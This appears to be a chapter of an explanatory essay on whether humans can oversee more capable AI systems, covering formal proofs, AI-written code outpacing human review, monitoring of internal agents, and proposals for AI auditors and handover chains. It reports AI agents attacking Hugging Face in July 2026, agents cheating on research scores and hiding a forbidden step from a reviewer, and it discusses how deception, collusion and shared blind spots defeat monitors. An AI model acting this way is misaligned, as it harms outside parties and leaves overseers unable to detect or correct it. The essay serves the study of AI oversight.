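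A judge with limited computing time can settle any question in PSPACE by listening to two debaters, if both play perfectly. A judge who hears one fixed argument from a single adviser can settle only problems in NP, whose positive answers have short proofs that are easy to check. Most complexity theorists believe that NP is much smaller than PSPACE, though nobody has proved it.

Debate needs no random numbers, but unlike in an interactive proof, a lying debater loses only if an honest opponent finds the right reply. Real debaters have limited computing power, so the honest one may not find it, as in the prime-number example. The judge must also assess the final position correctly, which is easy on a game board but much harder when the last disagreement is about whether a source is reliable.

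### Questions without a certificate

To use Lean or either theorem, someone must first state what would make an answer correct. Mathematicians had done this for the Riemann Hypothesis long before Claude existed, but a government that asks an AI system how to reduce poverty can't do the same. It could ask for a proof that poverty falls in a particular economic model. A proof assistant could check that proof, but not whether the model describes the country. Officials would have to judge that, and the AI system might understand the country better than they do.

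Some security claims are easier to specify than others. An engineer can specify that a program never reads outside its allotted memory, and someone can then prove that it doesn't. "Nobody can break into this network" is much harder to specify, because it covers methods of attack that the engineer has never thought of. The owner in the principal–agent models had the same trouble with actions she didn't know about. On questions of value, people disagree about what would count as a correct answer.

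A system's motives are even further from anything a kernel could check. Nobody knows how to define "intends to deceive its developers" in terms of the billions of numbers inside a neural network. The kernel's certificate is useful because the kernel accepts any valid proof, whatever the motives of the system that wrote it. For the same reason, even a thousand valid proofs are not evidence about those motives.

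### Proofs about software and AI systems

Engineers have extended formal proof some way beyond mathematics. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a proof that the code of seL4, the core of a small operating system, does what its formal specification requires. The code was under 10,000 lines long, and the proof was about twenty times as long. The proof assumed that the hardware worked as the researchers' model described. In 2018 other researchers published Spectre, a family of attacks that steal secrets through timing effects inside processors. A proof about a program's code can be correct and still not cover attacks like these, because its model of the machine leaves out timing.

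AI could make such proofs much easier to produce, as it has in mathematics. The Lean project's events include a 2026 meeting on software verification and the release of TorchLean, which connects Lean with PyTorch, a popular tool for building neural networks. The solver in *FormalJudge* applies similar checks to records of AI agents' actions.

The most ambitious proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues. They want developers to combine a mathematical model of the world, a formal specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the AI system meets the specification in that model. If this worked, a weak overseer could accept a plan from a far more capable system, whatever its goals. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow weaker certificates, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of harm.

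Critics doubt that anyone could write the first two parts for the situations that matter most. A model of a lift and its motor can be accurate enough to prove that the doors won't open between floors. A model that could rule out harm from a new drug would have to include a lot of human biology that nobody knows, and a model of how millions of people will respond to an AI system's advice seems even further away. Supporters can answer that narrow certificates are still valuable and that developers could confine powerful systems to tasks that have them. That answer is reasonable for a system that designs computer chips or proves theorems, but confining systems this way gives up much of what people hope to gain from superhuman advice.

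If AI systems also wrote the models and specifications, people would have to judge those documents without a kernel to help them. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis is short, and specialists could check it against more than a century of textbooks. A specification of acceptable outcomes for a whole economy might run to thousands of pages with no textbook to compare it with, so a mistake or deliberate loophole would be much easier to miss.

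## AI-written code and research inside AI laboratories: is the gap already here?

Few programs come with a formal proof, so software companies have long relied on peer checking, in which a second engineer reads each change before it goes live. AI systems now write most of the changes inside AI companies, including many that help to build the next AI systems. Today's systems are near-human rather than superhuman, so if the reply about peers is right, the people around them should still be able to monitor, check and overrule them.

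### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic thinks 80 per cent is an underestimate, because its tracking misses some of Claude's code and automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Google also report that AI writes 75 per cent or more of their new code.

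An engineer can decide exactly what a program should do and leave only the typing to Claude, so Anthropic also measures how much of the work Claude directs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale Anthropic uses, which comes from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from level 0, where AI has no part in the work, to level 5, where AI works with no person involved. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result.

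In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

Both figures come from Anthropic, which has commercial reasons to make Claude look capable, and its own models rated the work behind the second figure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let independent evaluators into the company to verify such numbers. The results of an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff were more modest. Staff reported using Claude in 60 per cent of their work, but most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it.

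In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude multiplied their output by about four, which Anthropic suspects is also too high. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also warns in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that answers to such surveys are hard to calibrate. The eightfold figure may still be more relevant to oversight, because somebody has to read the extra code whether or not it is useful.

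### What happened to review when output doubled

The most detailed evidence about review comes from an ordinary software company rather than an AI laboratory. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of the changes as AI-written.

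| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an automated tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company produced 3.1 times as many changes as before, partly because it had more developers, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. For every 100 changes it used to produce, about 11 had no human reviewer. It now produced about 310 in place of those 100, and roughly 99 had no human reviewer, nine times as many as before.

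A typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers were no less attentive to AI-written changes than to others. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, the AI-written ones were about as likely to have a human reviewer, received about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get through review.

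The company's measures of quality stayed almost the same. The share of changes that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one, usually because it caused trouble) fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same project.

He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't think it rules out some harm. Reverts per developer rose, but more slowly than the number of changes, so the share of changes reverted fell partly because the total had grown. Developers may also have given AI the safer jobs. And if code becomes impossible to maintain after three years, that won't show up as a revert in the first three months.

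A flat revert rate is even weaker evidence of whether oversight is working, because developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem. If people read less of the code, they would notice fewer faults, and that alone would tend to keep the rate down. A fault that an AI system had hidden well wouldn't appear in the figures.

### Why faults get through faster than output grows

Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, gives a simple model of what happens when output outgrows review. He applies it to changes that rely on out-of-date knowledge about a project, but the arithmetic works for any fault that a reader might catch. Suppose agents make r changes a week and people can read c of them, where r is at least c. If a share q of the changes are faulty, and a reader spots a fault with probability d, the number of faulty changes that get through each week is

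r × q × (1 − d × c/r).

In a hypothetical example, reviewers can read 100 changes a week, 10 per cent of changes are faulty, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the faults in the changes they read. If agents produce 100 changes a week, 2 faulty ones get through. If they produce 200, 12 get through, because half the changes go unread. Doubling output therefore increases missed faults sixfold, even though the agents' error rate and the reviewers' skill haven't changed. To keep missed faults at 2 a week with the higher output, the agents would have to cut their error rate from 10 per cent to about 1.7 per cent.

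Gholinejad's paper promotes his own tool, and his model isn't based on data from any company. The model also assumes that reviewers pick changes without regard to risk. A company that sent its riskiest changes to human reviewers and let the rest through unreviewed would do better than the formula predicts, provided it could tell which changes were risky without reading them.

### Review in AI projects

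Bodkin and colleagues found similar signs in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. They compared early 2024, when they could detect no AI use in the changes, with the three quarters to June 2026. By the end, the typical regular contributor was submitting 183 per cent more code. People still reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes with no detectable AI use, but comments per thousand lines fell to 46 per cent of their earlier level. On changes with detectable AI use, they fell to 36 per cent. That is roughly what would happen if reviewers wrote as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. Better code would also attract fewer comments, and the study can't separate these explanations.

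Review was much less common for changes from 42 accounts that use automation to submit them in bulk. People reviewed about half of these changes in early 2024 and less than 30 per cent by the end, or about 40 per cent if only projects active throughout are counted.

Other studies differ on how closely people review AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes that a person made with AI received no explicit review before developers closed them. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Both findings can be true, since people may often leave AI-written code unreviewed but take it seriously when they do review it.

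Most of the evidence about the laboratories themselves comes from what their staff say. Anthropic reports that human review has become a new bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes "I myself barely look at raw code anymore" and thinks researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of work that models do. One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are people whose job was once to understand the code, but a few remarks can't show how common their experience is.

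### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. In the paper's terms, people oversee a process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it. An organisation's capacity for oversight depends on its expertise, staff and tools, but an organisation may not use all of its capacity, because oversight takes time and money.

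An oversight gap can open without a capability gap. The company in He and colleagues' study had three times as many changes to oversee but only 50% more reviewers, and it chose to make up most of the difference with automated tools. Its engineers could presumably have read every change if they had spent less time producing new ones. The reverse is also possible, since a proof assistant can check a theorem whose author is far more capable than the people who rely on it.

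Chan and colleagues expect automation to narrow the gap in some ways and widen it in others. AI systems leave detailed records of what they do, and they can free researchers to spend more time on oversight. More capable systems might also make fewer mistakes and so need less oversight. But AI systems also produce more work to review, and their results may be harder to understand. Researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors. A company could also use the time it saves to build more capable models faster, which would increase the need for oversight.

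Nobody has quantified the gap. Chan and colleagues track only changes in how much oversight is needed, because people disagree about how much is worthwhile. They suggest indirect measures, such as how researchers spend their time and how often reviewers miss defects.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a more direct test. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research or engineering and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work. If staff didn't understand a quarter of their work, 17 audits of randomly selected pieces would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If they didn't understand 5 per cent, auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance.

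No laboratory has tried this yet. The auditors would need specialist expertise, so the method works only while specialists can follow the research. Under the proposal, staff would also not have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can fully explain that.

### Can specialists still judge the research?

More time would help reviewers only if they could still tell good work from bad. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way.

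There were only two cases, and the judges were about as well placed as anyone could be, because they had already studied the same questions. A reviewer new to the subject might have accepted the work. Even so, in both cases specialists could judge the agents' research, despite the agents' skill at engineering.

OpenAI reported in September that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. This suggests that people still find and correct problems in the agents' work. But as Bodkin and colleagues point out, a count of interventions doesn't distinguish someone who understood the code from someone who saw a bad result and told the agent to try again.

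The same ambiguity affects a trend at Anthropic, where staff have corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often for a year. Claude probably makes fewer mistakes now, but staff would also correct it less if they were reading less of its work.

Anthropic has more directly compared Claude's research judgement with that of its own researchers. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

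Anthropic chose these moments because the researchers had made mistakes, which favours the models. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. On this evidence, the models can often improve on a researcher's bad decision but seldom on a good one, so researchers are still at least their equals. The judge was also a Claude model, however, and may share the other models' blind spots.

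AI systems are already far ahead of people on some narrower tasks. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system, and the faster version must still pass the same correctness tests. The average speedup was about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. These figures depend heavily on how slow the original program was, but a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

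This lead does little damage to oversight if the tests are good, because anyone can run them and time the program. A high score is less reassuring when it is a proxy for something else. In another experiment, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker AI model supervise a stronger one. A method scored zero if the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People could find this out because they had a way to test the method besides the score.

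### Watching 30,000 agents

AI agents are easier to monitor than people. Chan and colleagues note that developers can watch agents continuously, which few employees would accept. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that an automated monitor checked every action before they took it. The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000.

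People review very few of the agents' records. A second system checks the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, then go to people. Human monitoring at this scale therefore depends almost entirely on whether the automated monitors select the right cases.

The number of blocked actions can't settle that, because it doesn't show how many harmful actions the monitor let through. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company secretly instruct an AI system to sabotage the company's research, for example by spoiling an experiment, and see whether its normal oversight notices. This would at least measure how well the company catches the kinds of sabotage its own staff can think of.

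### The July 2026 attack

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, and it then acted to contain them. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

Monitoring failed when it was most needed, because an attack involving hundreds of agents had ended a week before their developer identified them. The monitoring was still partly useful, since the surviving records let investigators later estimate how many agents had joined.

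A non-specialist can judge that agents being tested shouldn't be attacking another company. The people at OpenAI would have recognised the problem if they had seen it in time.

OpenAI overruled the agents too late to prevent the attack, but it regained control. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

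*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order matters because an overseer can intervene only if it recognises that something is wrong and has the power to act. OpenAI had the power to stop its agents but didn't know it needed to. The paper also distinguishes real-time oversight, which stops a harmful action before it does damage, from systemic oversight, which redesigns or retrains a system to prevent future harm. Real-time oversight failed in July, but systemic oversight was still possible.

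It is hard to imagine this happening in a company of 1,200 people, because a plan that needed 700 of them would almost certainly have reached someone who objected and warned management. About 500 agents stayed out of the attack, but that didn't lead OpenAI to find it in time. Although the agents weren't unanimous, this is the danger of giving an organization's work to many copies of the same AI.

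Some of the protection that worked came from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face had its own reasons to look for intruders, and it made the attack public four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Victims can act as a check only if they can see the harm. A hidden flaw in the next AI model, for instance, might have no victim for months.

OpenAI's pause shows that a laboratory can still stop its systems. Anthropic argues that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that doing so would mostly change which company was in the lead. A company could therefore remain fully able to overrule its systems but be reluctant to do so, especially when the evidence of danger is less obvious than an attack on another firm.

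### Which gaps exist now

| Kind of gap | Present position | Main effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Already here in software | People check a smaller share of the work |
| Speed | Already here | People may find out too late to stop an action |
| Narrow skill | Already here on some tasks with a clear score | Small if the score measures the right thing |
| Research judgement | Not here for specialists, on limited evidence | Specialists can still reject bad work |
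| Persuasion | Here in text conversations with the public, untested on trained overseers | Unknown |

According to the reply about peers, people will lose their protections when a system becomes too capable for them to understand. The evidence from software suggests that they can lose some of these protections earlier, while they still understand the work, because there is too much of it or it happens too fast for peers to check.

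A gap in volume is easier to close than a gap in skill. Gholinejad points out that a company can limit its agents to the number of changes people can read, though it would then give up much of what the agents could do. The company can also partly close a gap in speed by making agents wait for approval before they do anything hard to reverse.

This option may not last, because AI can also make the overseers less skilled. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. On average, those who used AI ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs than those who didn't, and they weren't significantly faster. Experienced engineers may keep their skills for longer than it takes beginners to learn them. But reviewers are usually people who once wrote a lot of code themselves, and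 a company whose new staff have never done so may no longer be able to close the gap by slowing down.

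## AI systems as the missing peers: proposals to have them check one another

Software companies already use AI to review code that people have no time to read. People overseeing a superhuman system would have a harder problem, because they might not understand its work even with unlimited time. Another AI system might understand it. If AI systems could check one another, and people could act on their reports, a superhuman system would have peers.

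### Auditors that earn rewards for finding fault

The child heir in Cotra's analogy can't tell which applicants are schemers. Holden Karnofsky suggests in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* that the applicants might criticise one another until the child only has to verify some basic facts. Developers could likewise train some AI systems to audit others by criticising their plans, checking their behaviour at random and looking inside their neural networks for signs of deception.

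His example is security flaws in software. An AI system with plans of its own might notice a flaw and keep it secret for later use. Developers could train another system that earns rewards only for finding and fixing flaws, so that it gains more from revealing a flaw than from saving it. They could also have several of these systems compete, rewarding each for flaws that the others missed. A system that kept a flaw secret would then lose the reward, and a rival might reveal the flaw anyway.

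Karnofsky thinks AI auditors could also make deception harder to learn. A system that answers questions for human raters can do well with answers that merely sound right. If an equally capable auditor looks for evidence that the answers are misleading, the system has to deceive something much like a copy of itself.

People who adopt this plan must trust that the auditors want what their training rewards. Karnofsky warns that an auditor might develop other goals and serve them best by hiding the most serious problems it found. They must also be able to judge the auditor's accusations. Karnofsky is unsure whether an eight-year-old could work out the truth if one adult accused another of deceiving her and the second adult denied it. The debate experiments suggest that she would have a better chance if she could test some of the adults' claims.

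Karnofsky would use a mixture of AI systems as auditors, including some with deliberately limited abilities, to make it harder for them to collude with the systems they audit. A powerful system would have to deceive all of them as well as the people. He worries more that AI systems will improve so quickly that these methods stop working without anybody noticing.

### Making collusion fail

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler argues that people could safely use superintelligent systems without trusting any of them individually. He had the idea by about 1990, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it.

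Drexler proposes dividing a large task among many AI systems, as a company divides work among departments. Some systems would compete to propose plans and others would criticise them. People would choose a plan, advised by other competing systems. Specialised agents would then carry it out in small steps while other systems monitored them and reported to people. The arrangement could be extremely capable without a single superintelligent agent in charge.

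It would fail if the systems secretly cooperated against the people, so Drexler lists the conditions that make this easier or harder.

| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few have to take part | Many have to take part |
| Effect of a refusal | The plan still works | One refusal ruins the plan |
| Similarity | They share histories and goals | They have different histories and opposed goals |
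| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Messages pass only through limited channels |
| Decisions | They decide repeatedly and see one another's choices | They decide once and see little |
| Knowledge | They all know the situation | Each knows only part of it |

He argues that developers have good practical reasons to prefer the conditions in the right-hand column. For example, different systems suggest a wider range of answers, and varied critics catch more mistakes. People would have to trust the arrangement itself, which includes trusting that the critics really differ and that no messages pass outside the permitted channels.

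Drexler makes a good case that collusion isn't inevitable, but the conditions for preventing it must all hold at once. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents stayed out of the July attack on Hugging Face, but that didn't prevent it. Having many agents offers little protection if a plan can succeed without all of them. Developers may also have practical reasons to let systems communicate freely, since agents that share results can build on one another's work.

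### Handing safety research to AI

Karnofsky and Drexler both leave the final judgement to people. Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a plan in 2025 for what to do once that judgement no longer makes much difference. He imagines agents completing 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day. A person still presses a button to approve each release, but wouldn't know if the agents were inventing their safety results.

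Clymer wants researchers to concentrate on making one handover safe, instead of working out for themselves how to make a superintelligence safe. Systems of about human ability are easier to test than superintelligent ones, and they could do the later work. His plan has several versions, but the main one is a chain:

1. Developers build agents at least as capable as the safety researchers they will replace. They interview the agents and give them trial work, as an employer would. They might also remove a year's safety research from the training data and see whether the agents can rediscover it.
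2. Developers establish that the agents aren't faking good behaviour to pass the tests.
3. The agents start building a slightly more capable successor. They question one another as they work, and make their safety tests harder as the work becomes harder.
4. The agents check that the successor isn't faking good behaviour either, then hand over to it.
5. The successor does the same for the next system, and so on up to superintelligence.

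Clymer judges how safe this is by comparing it with leaving people in charge, not in absolute terms. People also make mistakes and leak secrets, and might even help a hostile AI. He still thinks developers should test AI agents much more strictly than they test people, because they know much less about the agents.

His argument works like a proof by induction. Its premises are that the agents at the start keep themselves safe at least as well as human overseers would, and that if they do so at one stage, they will do so at the next. It follows that they will do so at every stage. Even if this is right, it shows only that the agents do at least as well as people, which might not be good enough. The step from one stage to the next is also hardest to believe late in the chain, when the systems least resemble anything people have tested.

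Clymer compares good behaviour to a ball in a bowl. If the ball is pushed a little way up the side, it rolls back. Similarly, if a small change makes the agents' behaviour worse, they find and repair whatever went wrong. The calculations for nested oversight left out such repairs, so every extra step added another chance of failure. Clymer admits he doesn't know whether the comparison is accurate.

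As a second defence, in case some of the agents have bad motives, Clymer suggests that developers have several agents test one another, so that all of them would have to misbehave at about the same time to escape notice. He compares the agents to Romanians under Nicolae Ceaușescu. Most had come to hate him years before he fell, but they couldn't easily coordinate against him. Clymer expects capable agents to escape this kind of control eventually, though, and thinks similar agents might predict one another's choices well enough to coordinate.

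### Can people train a better judge than themselves?

Eliezer Yudkowsky asked Clymer how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. Developers can often train a system to solve a problem if they can verify the solutions. If they can't, training tends to reward answers that exploit their mistakes.

Yudkowsky gave the example of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose forecasts he thought put advanced AI too far in the future. He imagined that in 2020 it had trained an AI only on Open Philanthropy's writing, and that its judges preferred essays that said AI was even less dangerous than they believed. He didn't see how that AI could learn to tell the judges they were wrong. Other readers thought he had misrepresented the forecasts, which covered a wide range of dates, but his argument doesn't depend on the example.

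Clymer responded by proposing an AI that imitates Yudkowsky. Developers would first build a faithful imitation of three months of his work. Many copies of it would then build and check an imitation of six months of his work, and the process would repeat for a year and eventually decades. Each imitation would only have to judge a successor slightly more capable than itself.

Clymer added that developers should teach an AI how careful people change their minds, rather than which conclusions to reach. After enough work, it might then reach conclusions its trainers would have rejected at the start. This is a better answer to the Open Philanthropy example, but it doesn't remove the problem, because judges who reward reassuring essays may also think the most reasonable way to change one's mind is the one that leads to a reassuring answer.

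Yudkowsky compared the plan to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. Even if each group is only slightly cleverer than the one controlling it, the group with an IQ of 60 might not end up in charge.

Clymer accepted the comparison, except that he said each group would create the next instead of controlling it. The people at the start couldn't force the last system to do what they wanted, but he thought they could still trust it, because each system in the chain would have had good reason to trust its successor.

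This answer gives up part of what a peer provides. People trust a surgeon partly because other surgeons can check her work and stop her from operating. Nobody can overrule the last system in Clymer's chain, so people would be relying on its good character, and their evidence for that would come from a series of systems that they mostly couldn't check either.

Another commenter doubted that many short pieces of work could replace one long one, and said that the research organisation Ought had tried something similar without success. Clymer replied that the imitation was only an illustration, and that he expects the early successors to learn mostly from tasks whose answers developers can verify, with some further training on harder-to-verify tasks at the end. That leaves open whether a system that is good at verifiable tasks will also be good at judging safety.

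Ruling out deception might not be enough either. One reader imagined a kind musician put in charge of a country's economy. He could do enormous damage even though his kindness was real, because being pleasant to other musicians didn't teach him to make economic policy.

### After a system fails the test

Clymer thinks people's main job is to detect and prevent faked good behaviour in the first systems of the chain. Yudkowsky expected any successful imitation of himself to become dangerous. Clymer agreed this might happen by default, but thought researchers could learn to avoid it.

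Oliver Habryka, another critic of the plan, asked what developers should do when they find such behaviour. If they train the system until the warning signs disappear, they may only teach it to hide them. Clymer suggested training against one detection method and using another to check whether the deception was gone. Developers could then keep changing their training methods until they stopped producing deceptive systems.

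Habryka doubted that developers could improve their methods this way, because they usually wouldn't know whether they had made progress or just lost the signal. He considered this nearly the whole alignment problem. He did think some progress by trial and error was possible if developers constantly suspected they were fooling themselves, and Clymer agreed that they needed to be suspicious.

Another reader proposed using a detector only to decide which systems to discard. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of deceptive systems and never accuses an honest one. Developers discard every system that fails and start again with a different training method. If 20 per cent of new systems are deceptive, about 5 per cent of those that pass will be deceptive. But if 90 per cent of new systems are deceptive, 64 per cent of those that pass will be.

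Discarding the systems that a detector flags as deceptive works well if deception is fairly rare. Habryka expected early systems to be deceptive, in which case even a good detector might not be enough. The detector's success rate could also fall over time. Another commenter compared repeated discarding to evolution, saying it is slower than training directly against the detector but might still produce systems that the detector misses.

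### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Drexler's precautions are mainly against systems that conspire, but two systems that have never communicated can still miss the same fault, for example because they learned from the same data.

The table shows how much extra checkers help if each one misses 10 per cent of faults. In the case between independent and identical checkers, all of them miss the same 2 per cent of faults, and their other misses are independent.

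| Checkers | Faults missed if independent | Faults missed with a shared 2% blind spot | Faults missed if identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 2.0% | 10% |

If checkers share a blind spot, increasing their number from three to ten makes almost no difference. Adding one checker that missed half of all faults but didn't share the blind spot would help much more, reducing missed faults from 2.1 to about 1 per cent. People might therefore still be useful as checkers after AI systems had become better at the job, as long as they could recognise some of the faults that the systems missed.

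Adding checkers also increases the number of false objections. If each one wrongly objects to 5 per cent of good work, ten independent checkers will between them object to about 40 per cent of it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar AI models' mistakes are. They had to allow for the fact that accurate models agree with one another simply because they are usually right. If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and fail independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

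k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If these two models were both right or both wrong on 91 per cent of questions, k would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. They would then both be wrong on 5.5 per cent of questions, instead of the 1 per cent expected by chance. Goel and colleagues' own measure is similar, but it also depends on how confident the models are and whether they choose the same wrong answer.

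The researchers asked nine models to judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without giving the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. One large Qwen model judged 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers to be right and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test.

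The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received averaged 0.84. Some of this was justified, because more accurate models tend to resemble capable judges and also deserve better marks. After Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The bias extended beyond models from the judge's own family, so choosing a judge from another company may not remove it.

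They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that continues, AI checkers will become less independent as people come to rely on them more.

This result has some limits. The judges were all 2024 models, and mistakes on exam questions may not predict whether two systems would miss the same act of sabotage. The measure also assumes that independent models fail on random questions. Real models tend to find the same questions difficult, so some of the overlap may come from the questions rather than the models. The overlap would still be a problem for an overseer, who most needs a second opinion in difficult cases.

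More recent experiments offer only indirect evidence on shared mistakes. Carro and colleagues found in 2026 that panels of AI judges didn't reliably do better than single judges. But Elasky and colleagues found that, in most of their pairings, a second copy of the model that had written a solution helped a weaker judge recognise mistakes in it. A copy can apparently still be a useful critic, perhaps because noticing a mistake in finished work is easier than avoiding it.

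### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

Clymer's chain begins with AI agents that can do useful safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested part of this with agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, including lying under pressure, agreeing with users' false beliefs and revealing private information.

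Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on the model for about half an hour and used the score to choose what to try next. Each score combined three to five safety tests, and a method scored zero unless it improved the model's results on all of them. The agents never saw the test questions, and methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

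For all ten problems, the best-scoring method also improved the model's results on another test that the agents didn't know about. The methods the researchers selected for further study still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one test to improve on, their methods didn't generalise.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, which took them 6.4 hours on average. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers paid people $150. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own.

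The comparison is unfair to the people, who couldn't see how well an idea worked and then improve it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues don't present the comparison as a direct contest. They think people should choose the tests and refine the promising methods that agents find.

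They also tried something closer to a link in Clymer's chain. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, and it came close to the released version's scores. But the experiment covered only the same ten problems, so it doesn't show that the resulting model was safe in other ways.

AI systems also checked one another in the study. Before an agent could test a method, another copy of Opus 4.8 had to read the code and approve it. The researchers found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data to imitate the tests, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. Monitoring found these cases, which is encouraging, but nobody knows how many it missed.

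The agents shared a forum and a leaderboard and kept notes between attempts, all of which moved them closer to the left-hand column of Drexler's table. The researchers allowed this so that the agents could build on one another's work instead of repeating it, and other developers will often have the same reason to allow it.

The most important limit is that people already knew how to measure all ten problems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers research that people find hard to judge. Even if no agent sabotages this research, it may contain serious mistakes that neither the agents nor the people notice. Developers would then wrongly believe the next system was safe. Having more agents review the work wouldn't help if they all made the same mistakes.

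### What an AI checker needs to be a peer

An AI checker must first be capable enough to judge the work. This may be the easiest requirement to meet, since anyone who has built a superhuman system can run a second copy of it. But nobody would know whether to trust the copy either. A weaker system would be easier for people to test, but it might not understand the work it had to check.

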